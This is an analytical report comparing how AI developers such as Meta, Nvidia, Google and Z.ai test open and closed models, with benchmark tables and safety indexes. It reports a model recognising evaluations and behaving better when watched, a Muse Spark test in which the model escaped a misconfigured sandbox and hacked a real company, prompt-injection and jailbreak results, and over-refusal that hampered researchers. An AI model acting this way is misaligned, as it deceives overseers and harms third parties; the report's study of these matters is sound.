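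FORTRESS has 500 dangerous prompts, such as disguised requests for help with a weapon or an attack, and 500 harmless ones that look similar. Scale first trained Lightning on examples of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, which cut the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Scale then trained it on examples of careful reasoning and on pairs of better and worse answers. This cut the score to 15.3 but made Lightning refuse about 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts, which might annoy some customers. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, did not fall.

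Thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, made more difference than the training. With thinking off, the hardened version scored 38.1, worse than the original with thinking on. Someone running Lightning at home can turn thinking off, so the lower, better scores apply only to people who leave it on.

The profiling test used Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which Nvidia designed to run on local machines and described in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). Profiling here means sorting people by traits that the model guesses, as when an employer asks which job candidates are probably foreign-born. Scale wrote 260 such requests and a lawful version of each, then trained Bolt on the tasks by rewarding it for the right response. After training, Bolt declined 59 percent of the profiling requests, up from 8 percent, and still completed 99.8 percent of the lawful ones. It also declined 54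 percent of profiling requests in two areas outside the training data, tenant screening and enforcement.

Scale's training took only 27 hours of processor time, so the original 8 percent looks more like an oversight than a saving. BBQ, the bias test that Nvidia lists for Lightning, would not have caught the problem. It includes questions that the given facts are not enough to answer, and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. A model can pass it and still sort applicants by religion when an employer tells it to. Even after Scale's training, Bolt complied with about four in ten profiling requests.

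Bolt did best against attacks that raise its operator's bill. Attackers can plant instructions in an email or a support ticket that make a model generate a lot of useless text. According to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), training Bolt to ignore such instructions cut the cost of running it by more than 70 percent, so the safety work "paid for itself". Businesses therefore have a financial reason to buy this protection, even though it means less work for Nvidia's chips on each task.

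Scale has a commercial interest in these results because it sells post-training to businesses and government agencies, and its announcement ends by inviting them to get in touch. Scale also wrote FORTRESS, built much of the training data and measured the improvement, so the hardened model may have learned to do well on Scale's own tests. An outside laboratory would need to repeat the work with prompts that Scale had never seen. The same caution applies to Scale's finding that the ordinary versions of Lightning and Super give fewer harmful answers than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. If that finding is confirmed, it counts in Nvidia's favor, because Nvidia achieved it before Scale did any training.

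The hardened models do not appear to be the ones that people download. Scale's announcement includes a benchmark about users in distress but no hardened weights, and it links to Nvidia's ordinary versions. Someone who follows the link to Lightning gets the model that scored 25.8, or 56.4 with thinking off. Nvidia could hardly have included the improvements at launch, since it released Lightning months before Scale published its results. Nemotron 4 Super will be a better test. If Nvidia knows that such cheap training works and still leaves it out, cost cannot be the reason.

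### AMD and Huawei

Nvidia's safety testing is a poor guide to how AMD tests Instella or Huawei tests Pangu. Nvidia probably loses little by delaying Nemotron. AMD has more to lose from a long round of tests, because a developer who gives up on Instella may well choose a model that runs best on Nvidia's hardware.

Huawei has a reason to release its own models quickly, because it is trying to draw developers away from Nvidia. But it also gains when other companies build models on its hardware, as the developer of GLM-5 did. In those cases Huawei sells the chips and leaves safety testing to the model's developer.

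## Safety testing at cloud and advertising companies

Nvidia gives away the whole Nemotron family, so nobody can compare how it tests free models with how it tests models it sells. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba each give away some models and keep others closed. Because a company's free and closed models share an owner and a culture, differences in how it tests them are better evidence about incentives than differences between Nvidia and OpenAI. However, companies tend to give away their less capable models, which may need less testing. Meta is the best case for this comparison because it has published detailed rules for both kinds of model and, in October 2026, gave away one nearly as capable as its best.

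### Meta's rules for releasing a model

When Meta released its open models in 2025, its framework did not require it to publish safety assessments. Meta announced stricter rules in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires Meta to publish a "preparedness report" on every frontier model it releases, open or closed, with test results and the reasons for its decision. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so the law may explain part of the improvement.

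Meta's framework covers three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Testers first rate a model without its safeguards. A model is "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so. Meta may release a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced its risk to "moderate or lower".

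Meta first tests a model's hacking ability with simple capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. If it solves at least 75 percent of the exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, testers must give it harder tests, such as getting through a network of several defended machines. Meta treats the model as high risk and does not deploy it until those tests are finished. One complete break-in that sets off no alarms is enough to confirm the high-risk rating.

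The standard for biological weapons looks weaker. For example, Meta would require safe answers to at least 80 percent of the requests in the BioTIER test, and to at least 40 percent when testers use typical jailbreaks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60 percent of the requests that use jailbreaks. Meta says it may raise these thresholds for more dangerous models.

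Meta's written rules are stricter for open models than for closed ones. When Meta considers publishing a model's weights, its testers must assume that an attacker will retrain the model, and must train it on dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. Meta also keeps some of its safety tests away from the staff who train the model, so that they can't train it to pass. Nvidia, by contrast, used the same dataset to filter Lightning's training data and to evaluate the trained model.

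The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, hold the power to stop a release. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models. Employees may report breaches of the framework anonymously, but their reports go to Wang and the Director as well as to an internal governance team. The board oversees overall compliance and has no stated role in individual releases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has proposed involving independent directors in AI safety governance, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026). Their involvement would help if they could block a release.

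Meta openly mentions commercial considerations in one place, where it promises to protect a critical-risk model's weights from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The qualification is odd because it applies to the most dangerous category but not to the high-risk category.

### Muse Spark before and after Meta began selling it

Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026 inside its assistant, Meta AI, and described the tests in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. On July 9 it released version 1.1 to outside developers as well, through a paid interface. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated the same day and is more than 110 pages long. Meta gave a small group of outside users access before the launch.

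Without safeguards, version 1.1 reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta could not rule out that level for hacking. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced both risks to moderate or lower. The results below are for both versions, tested without the filters that Meta adds on its servers.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2% | 0.5% |
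| Planted instructions that the model obeyed (AgentDojo) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Risk score on disguised dangerous requests (FORTRESS) | 20.2 | 12.3 |
| Refusals of biological weapons requests (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Hacking exercises solved on the first attempt (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Score on practical virology questions (VCT) | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The model became much harder to misuse in the three months when Meta turned it from a feature of a free assistant into a product for businesses. Defenders of chip makers and cloud companies would predict this, since businesses care about planted instructions that could make an agent leak their data. But the improvement was not limited to faults that paying customers notice, because Meta also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which mostly protects outsiders. The model's refusals of biological requests were already close to the maximum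 before the change. Version 1.1 could also use more tools than version 1.0, which gave Meta a reason to make it safer whoever was paying.

The scores may overstate the improvement. Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, examined a near-final copy of the first Muse Spark and found that it recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. In version 1.1, Meta's score for situational awareness rose from 29.3 to 55.1, about the level of competing models, while the score for harmful behavior in the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 47.7 to 1.1. Some of that fall could have occurred because the model recognized the test and behaved better.

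Meta's other outside testers included Irregular, a security company that tested hacking ability, and Gray Swan, which organized attacks on the model's use of tools. Meta also lists FORTRESS under third-party testing, but that test is less independent than the label suggests because Scale AI wrote it. Wang founded Scale, and Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025.

### The Irregular incident

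In one of these outside tests, Irregular ran a capture-the-flag exercise in a sandbox that should have had no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured it. The model got online, found a security flaw in a real company's systems, broke in and made changes.

A Meta spokesperson confirmed the breach on August 5, 2026, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Meta did not specify the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, in The Information, identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, citing people familiar with the matter. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed the model's identity or a full account of what happened inside the victim's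 systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted similar breaches (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Both companies make their money by selling models, so Meta's incident is weak evidence that advertising revenue makes a company careless. It became public the day after Meta launched Muse Code, its first coding agent, which must have been embarrassing for a company trying to win business customers.

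The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with questions about the sandbox, real-time detection of unusual behavior, and who at Meta authorizes weaker guardrails during tests. Weakening guardrails is a difficult problem because testers need a version that doesn't refuse in order to measure how dangerous a model could be, but using one makes thorough testing hazardous. Meta used such a version for some of its evaluations of version 1.1. A company that never tested for hacking could not have had this accident, so the number of such incidents is a bad measure of how careful a company is.

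In Meta's report, version 1.1 solved most of the simple exercises but scored 0.8 percent on ExploitGym and 0.5 percent on CyScenarioBench, two much harder tests. GPT-5.5 scored 14.8 and 26.0 percent. Meta refused to rule out the high-risk rating, although it could have called the model weak at hacking based on the hard tests alone. The breach suggests that Meta was right, presumably because many real companies are easier to break into than the networks in a difficult test.

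It is unclear whether the breach happened before or after the July launch. MacCarthy says only that Meta disclosed it weeks after developers had gained access. If Meta already knew in July, it should have told its customers then. Meta's framework requires it to promptly update a model's report after a major incident that changes its assessment of the risk.

### Muse Spark Open

On October 15, Meta gave away an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had received additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and had met the framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

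This release is the hardest test of Meta's rules. For version 1.1, Meta reduced the risk from high to moderate with several layers of protection. Some were inside the model, such as training it to refuse requests. Others depended on Meta's servers, where staff can deter persistent abusers and look for suspicious patterns in long-term use. Downloaded weights lack the server protections, and attackers can remove the refusals.

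To follow its own framework, Meta must therefore have concluded one of two things about Muse Spark Open:

- The model remains below the high-risk level even after an attacker retrains it. This would be surprising, because Meta rated the first Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons in April, and later versions have generally become more capable. Meta could have removed dangerous knowledge from the open version, but it had already filtered the training data of the first Muse Spark, and that was not enough to keep it below the threshold.
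- Its safeguards survive retraining by a determined attacker. This would be a considerable technical advance. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining, but they were less than a hundredth of Muse Spark Open's size.

Meta did not say in the announcement which of these it had found. It said the results "demonstrate strong safeguards", but safeguards can be strong against jailbreaks and weak against retraining.

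Meta also reported sooner on its closed models. It dated the report on version 1.1 to launch day and gave a reasoning mode of the closed model a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. People could download Muse Spark Open before the full report on it existed. Meta did not clearly break its rules, which require a report "in a timely manner", and the model card gave outsiders something to examine on the first day. But the open model should have the earlier report, because Meta can still restrict a closed model if outside experts find a serious mistake in its report, but can't withdraw copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

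Meta had introduced a stronger, closed model three days earlier in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang gave security and performance as reasons for keeping it proprietary. A company that wanted to charge for its best model would also keep it closed, so outsiders can't tell how much security mattered in the decision.

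### Muse Glimmer

Meta's smaller free model, Muse Glimmer, falls outside the framework. Released in August 2026, it has 30 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer. Meta trained it to imitate Muse Spark, the company's flagship. In the model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, Meta explained that Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta therefore excluded Glimmer by comparing it with its own flagship, whereas Nvidia excludes Nemotron by comparing it with the best models from any company.

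Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas. Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests on Glimmer. Meta inferred the other two from Glimmer being weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had the same ratings. This inference is reasonable for the model as released but less convincing given that strangers can retrain it for hacking. The card does not mention any test of a version retrained that way.

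Meta argued mainly that Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it performs about as well as other free models of its size and worse than larger ones. The framework uses a stricter comparison, with what people could do without any general-purpose AI. By that standard, the existence of other dangerous models does not justify releasing another.

The difference matters because the existing models are already quite capable. Kimi K3 scored 48.0 percent on VCT in Meta's tests, close to the 49.7 percent of the first Muse Spark, which Meta considered high risk without safeguards. Glimmer scored 37.0 percent. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent when VCT's creators gave them questions in their own specialties. Making a weapon takes much more than answering such questions, and a second set of tests, on the practical obstacles that stop attackers, also supported Meta's rating. But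 a company that compares each release only with the previous one could keep finding that nothing had changed.

In a test of planted instructions, attacks on Glimmer succeeded 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 25.6 percent for Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Meta also compressed Glimmer to run on home computers, and accuracy fell by 1 percent or less across 15 benchmarks. As with Nvidia's compressed models, high accuracy does not show whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before compression.

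Glimmer received much less scrutiny than Muse Spark 1.1, but it is also a much weaker model. It still got more testing for dangerous knowledge than Nvidia reported for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, although Nvidia should have the stronger reason to test because it has business buyers. Meta's testers had already built the tests for Muse Spark, so running them again on Glimmer must have taken little extra work. A company that also sells a frontier model may test its free models better for this reason alone.

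### Gemini and Gemma

Google has had a *Frontier Safety Framework* since 2024. Version 3.1 is based on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, the framework requires Google to add protections. In the versions it published in 2025, Google left the final decision on deployment to an internal governance body.

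For its closed flagship model, Google published a separate report, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, with test results on weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation, and exploratory results on whether the model might act against its developers' wishes. Google also gave the UK government's AI Security Institute early access to the model and hired outside companies, including Apollo, to test it.

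Google does not seem to have published a comparable report for any Gemma model. In 2025, it reported a much smaller check of Gemma 3, using multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and concluded that the model had little knowledge of these topics. The usual justification for this is that Gemma models are small. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes versions with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters.

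Meta's tests give some reason to doubt that justification. Meta ran the same six tests on Gemma 4 for the Glimmer card and on Gemini 3.1 Pro for the Muse Spark report, so readers can compare an open and a closed model from both Meta and Google.

| Test (percent) | Gemma 4 31B (open) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Muse Glimmer (open) | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 50.6 | 46.2 | 41.5 | 53.2 |
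| Virology (VCT) | 43.5 | 44.6 | 37.0 | 52.0 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 54.0 | 62.9 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 85.9 | 89.5 | 86.5 | 89.0 |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP-Chem) | 80.5 | 86.3 | 75.2 | 87.0 |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 75.8 | 88.9 | 80.2 | 88.0 |

Gemma 4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in molecular biology and nearly matched it in virology. On average, Gemma was 4.7 points behind Gemini, while Glimmer was 9.7 points behind Muse Spark 1.1. These are a competitor's figures from two separate documents, and Gemini remains clearly better at some things, including laboratory procedures. Gemini is also likely to be far ahead at long, multi-step tasks, which these tests mostly don't measure. Still, if Gemini's knowledge of biology deserves a formal assessment, so does Gemma's, and users can retrain Gemma.

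Google advertises "frontier-level performance at each size" in the model card *Gemma 4 31B*. It could apply its safety framework to Gemma at any time, and has said the framework's methods are suitable for models that pose no severe risk. Google already owns the tests, so the remaining cost of applying them would be small.

Google therefore fits the critics' prediction best among the companies that make both kinds of model. The difference probably comes more from a belief that small models are harmless than from advertising, since Google also makes Gemini.

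### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, covers three AI abilities: help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and advanced autonomy. Staff first run quick benchmark tests. Strong results trigger a deeper assessment that rates the model's risk from low to critical, and a model at either of the two highest levels needs more safeguards before release. Senior executives or their delegates make the final decision.

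Microsoft's free Phi models are small, and most would be unlikely to trigger the deeper assessment. For Phi-4, released in December 2024, an internal red team spent two weeks posing as ordinary and hostile users to test whether the model would produce harmful content. Microsoft has not reported tuning Phi-4 for hacking or weapons work the way OpenAI tuned gpt-oss.

The executive summary of Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of models "at the true frontier" before release. It also asks for legal limits on AI systems that develop other AI systems by themselves, and for an external brake that could pause or shut down the most consequential systems.

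The July letter that Microsoft coordinated called for protections tied to demonstrated harms, but in December Microsoft wrote that "we should not wait for a crisis" before creating rules. Harms may have been demonstrated in between, since Microsoft cites loss-of-control incidents from the preceding six months.

Mandatory testing of frontier models would cost Microsoft little on its free models. It would mostly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Microsoft would bear some of the cost through its large stake in OpenAI. Like Nvidia's definition of a frontier model, such a rule would not cover open models slightly behind the leaders.

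Another of Microsoft's proposals suits open models better. Microsoft wants companies that rent out very large amounts of computing to check who their customers are and watch for signs of serious misuse. Muse Spark Open is too big for an ordinary computer, so many people will rent machines to run it, and a cloud company could notice some kinds of abuse that Meta cannot see. This check would not cover smaller models such as Glimmer.

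Amazon's Nova models are closed, so they can't be used to compare free and paid models. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, sets thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research. If a model crosses one, Amazon promises not to deploy it without adequate safeguards, and senior leaders make the decision. Amazon assessed Nova Premier under these rules and found it safe to release. The model went on sale in April 2025, but the detailed evaluation wasn't published until July, so late publication isn't limited to companies that give models away.

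Amazon still faces some of the retraining problem, because Nova Forge, a service it announced in December 2025, lets customers continue training from early copies of Nova. This training runs on Amazon's machines, where staff can refuse a customer or stop the work. Amazon loses some developers by keeping Nova's weights private, but it retains a safeguard that Alibaba and Meta give up by releasing theirs.

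### Alibaba and Tencent

Neither Alibaba nor Tencent seems to have published a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Both were among the 17 Chinese companies that signed the *AI Safety Commitments* (人工智能安全承诺) of China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. The signatories agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, and disclose more about how they manage safety. They did not agree on a level of danger at which they would have to stop. Huawei, a chip maker, and DeepSeek, whose main business is models, also signed.

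Chinese regulation is more precise, but it applies to services offered to the public. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求), requires providers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should.

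The 31 risks range from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy and trade secrets. The standard is therefore closer to Nvidia's content-safety tests than to OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. A set of voluntary government guidelines from September 2025, *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (人工智能安全治理框架2.0), does discuss the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons, and the spread of risks through open models.

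These rules give Alibaba a stronger reason to test the Qwen it hosts in China than the Qwen people download abroad. The two often share weights, so downloaders get whatever refusals Alibaba has trained into the hosted model. They do not get the hosted model's filters, although Alibaba gives away separate filter models called Qwen3Guard.

Qwen's technical reports have focused on what the models can do. Some of the most useful figures on Qwen3.6-27B's dangerous knowledge come from Meta, which tested it as a rival to Glimmer. Qwen3.6-27B scored 33.7 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the lowest of the three small models but above the virologists' average. Meta did not include Tencent's Hunyuan in the comparison.

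Alibaba seems to publish much less about its free models than Meta does, although by the defenders' argument it should publish more, because it earns hosting fees from businesses. Differences between the United States and China may explain this better than revenue does. American companies face pressure from California's law, the Senate and a large community of outside safety researchers, while Chinese regulators mostly ask about content and receive the answers privately. Alibaba may have tested whether Qwen can help with weapons and hacking without publishing the results.

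### What each company has reported

The table covers at least one recent or well-documented model from each company. "None apparent" means that the company does not seem to have published such a test, though it may have run one.

| Model | Dangerous-capability tests | Tests after hostile fine-tuning | Outside testers | Published before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Tests on a version without refusal training | Irregular, Gray Swan and others | Full report on launch day |
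| Meta: Muse Spark Open (open) | Framework assessment of the most severe risks | Required by Meta's framework; no results in the announcement | None named in the announcement | Model card on launch day, full report to follow |
| Meta: Muse Glimmer (open) | Chemical and biological; other ratings inferred | None apparent | None apparent | In the model card |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | Weapons, hacking, AI research, manipulation | Weights not released | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo and others | Around launch |
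| Google: Gemma 3 (open) | Multiple-choice questions on weapons topics | None apparent | None apparent | Around launch |
| Microsoft: Phi-4 (open) | None apparent; red team tested for harmful content | None apparent | None apparent | Around launch |
| Amazon: Nova Premier (closed) | Weapons, hacking, AI research | Weights not released | Yes | Detailed evaluation about two months after launch |
| Alibaba: Qwen (mostly open) | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | No report apparent |
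| Tencent: Hunyuan (many versions open) | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | No report apparent |

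## Whether a company's source of revenue predicts how safe its models are

Alibaba reports little about its safety work while Meta publishes long reports, which suggests that a company's source of revenue may matter little. How much safety work a model gets, and how much that work achieves, may depend instead on whether the developer publishes the weights, how capable the model is, which country's law applies, and who runs the company.

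The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into three zones. Developers may release models in the green zone and should hold back those in the red zone. They can manage a closed model in the yellow zone by restricting who uses it and how, but many of those restrictions stop working once the weights are public, whatever the developer sells.

Capability affects how much testing a model needs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones overall in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's testers at UK AISI, estimates the gap in hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Many free models are weaker still and may need less testing.

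The law affects what companies examine and publish. California requires safety frameworks, while Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A company's leaders decide whether to do more than the law requires. According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models similar to OpenAI's gpt-oss without running comparable evaluations. DeepSeek's business is models and Alibaba's is retail and cloud, so their sources of revenue can't explain why they behaved alike.

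### Z.ai and GLM-5.2

Selling models does not always make a company careful about safety. Z.ai, a Beijing company, depends on its models and has a lot to lose from a scandal. Its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when the company released it on June 16, 2026.

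The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. A model that never refuses such tasks has little protection against casual misuse, though some of Claude's refusals would also have frustrated legitimate researchers.

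CAISI ran more varied tests and got more mixed results:

- **Openly malicious hacking requests.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Building attacks step by step.** CAISI asked the model to exploit ten known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never refused. With only ten tasks, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26 percent.
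- **Sensitive biology questions.** GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models.
- **Hijacking of agents.** None of 31 public attacks made the model carry out an attacker's instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

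The hacking results help explain why SaferAI saw no refusals. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to malicious wording than to the task itself, so an attacker who describes the task neutrally gets help.

CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters switched on, and the open models without any added filters. A criminal would find the models in the same conditions, but this means some of the American advantage comes from closed weights rather than better training. CAISI is also part of the US government, which competes with China over AI, though it reported GLM-5.2's strengths as well as its faults. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to run these tests, which supports Microsoft's argument that open weights allow outside scrutiny.

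GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking, which mainly hurts the businesses that run agents, and worse on biology, where failures endanger outsiders. Critics of free models predict this pattern for chip makers, cloud companies and ad-funded companies, but GLM-5.2 comes from a company that sells models. The pattern most likely appears there too because every company listens to its paying customers, whatever it sells.

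Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. In August 2026 it decided to hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners and then released the weights.

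One of the critics' better pieces of evidence is that Z.ai and OpenAI, which both sell models, have each delayed a free model for safety tests, while Nvidia apparently has not. But capability may explain the difference. Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open models at hacking, and Nvidia has not had to decide whether to release a model with that ranking. Epoch later used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Z.ai's two-week delay evidently did not remove the ability that had worried the company.

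### RAND's review of 37 model families

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest survey of how developers test open models, published by the research organization RAND as *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They argue that companies mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, which miss the risks that openness adds. They propose four approaches for open models and looked for them in 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. One family fulfilled all four, while most fulfilled none.

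OpenAI's gpt-oss is the most likely candidate for the one success. Stephen Casper, one of the RAND authors, also worked on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with reported tests of hostile fine-tuning before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such tests as necessary for judging the worst case.

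OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company tested gpt-oss for worst-case risks. For biology, staff trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag exercises. Outside reviewers of the method included METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, which made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent recommendations.

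If gpt-oss is the family that passed, the only success belongs to a company that sells models, as critics would expect. But one success is almost no evidence about whether the source of revenue matters. Suppose, hypothetically, that 25 of the 37 families came from model sellers and 12 from everyone else. Even if revenue made no difference, the single success would fall among the model sellers 68 percent of the time. Seven families, all from model sellers, would have to pass before the probability of such a result by chance fell below one in twenty. The actual evidence is even weaker because families from the same company usually share a safety team and are not independent cases.

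Whichever family passed, every other family from a company that sells models fell short on at least one of the four approaches. So selling models is not enough to make a company test its open models properly.

The review ended before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Meta released Muse Spark Open. Meta's rules require tests after hostile fine-tuning, so Meta may become the first ad-funded company to pass, depending on what its full report contains.

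### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded the companies using public evidence and the companies' survey answers, collected up to June 3, 2026. Their letter grades convert to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table adds each company's main source of revenue.

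| Company | Main source of revenue | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own models | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Its own models | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Advertising; also cloud and paid models | US | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C |
| Meta | Advertising | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | Its own models | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- |
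| Alibaba Cloud | Online retail; also cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- |
| xAI | Mixed, as part of SpaceX | US | 0.65 (F) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | Its own models | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Its own models | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The five companies that sell models average 1.32, and Google, Meta and Alibaba average 1.40, so the source of revenue seems to make no difference. Country seems to make a large difference, since the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74.

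Z.ai and Alibaba are the most useful pair to compare. Both are Chinese and known for open models, but Z.ai sells models, while Alibaba earns its money elsewhere. They scored 0.88 and 0.87, with the same letter grade in five of the six areas. The Future of Life Institute attributes both ratings largely to Chinese regulation, not to the companies' own leadership on safety.

The American companies fit the critics' view better. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, while Google and Meta average 1.67. The pattern reverses in China, where Alibaba scored higher than the average of Z.ai and DeepSeek. The American result also depends on how one classifies xAI. Counting it as a model seller would lower that group's average to 1.86 and remove most of the gap.

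In these grades, the effect of a company's country is hard to separate from the effect of its models' openness. All five American companies had closed flagship models by June 2026, while the Chinese companies were known mainly for open ones. Nine grades can't show whether the Chinese companies scored badly because of their country's laws, their open weights or their disclosure habits.

The grades also depend partly on how much a company publishes. Alibaba did much better on current harms, which includes benchmark results, than on risk assessment, which depends on what a company reports about its testing. Meta did worse than Alibaba on current harms, although it publishes far more. None of the three companies with failing grades had answered the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. The index leaves out Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Amazon, so it can't be used to test predictions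 about chip makers.

Competition appears to affect companies whatever they sell. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

Transparency scores show a similar lack of connection with a company's source of revenue. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, including matters that have little to do with safety. Based on the scores listed by Aigazine, Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba average 34 percent, and Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral average 33 percent. These figures are out of date as a guide to current products because the models behind them include Llama 4, Qwen 3, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation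 model developers*.

IBM came first with 95 percent, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. IBM gives away its Granite models and earns its money from software, consulting and hardware, so it is a nearly ideal example for the view that business customers make a company careful. Writer and AI21 sell models, but also mainly to businesses. A company's type of customer may therefore matter more than what it sells.

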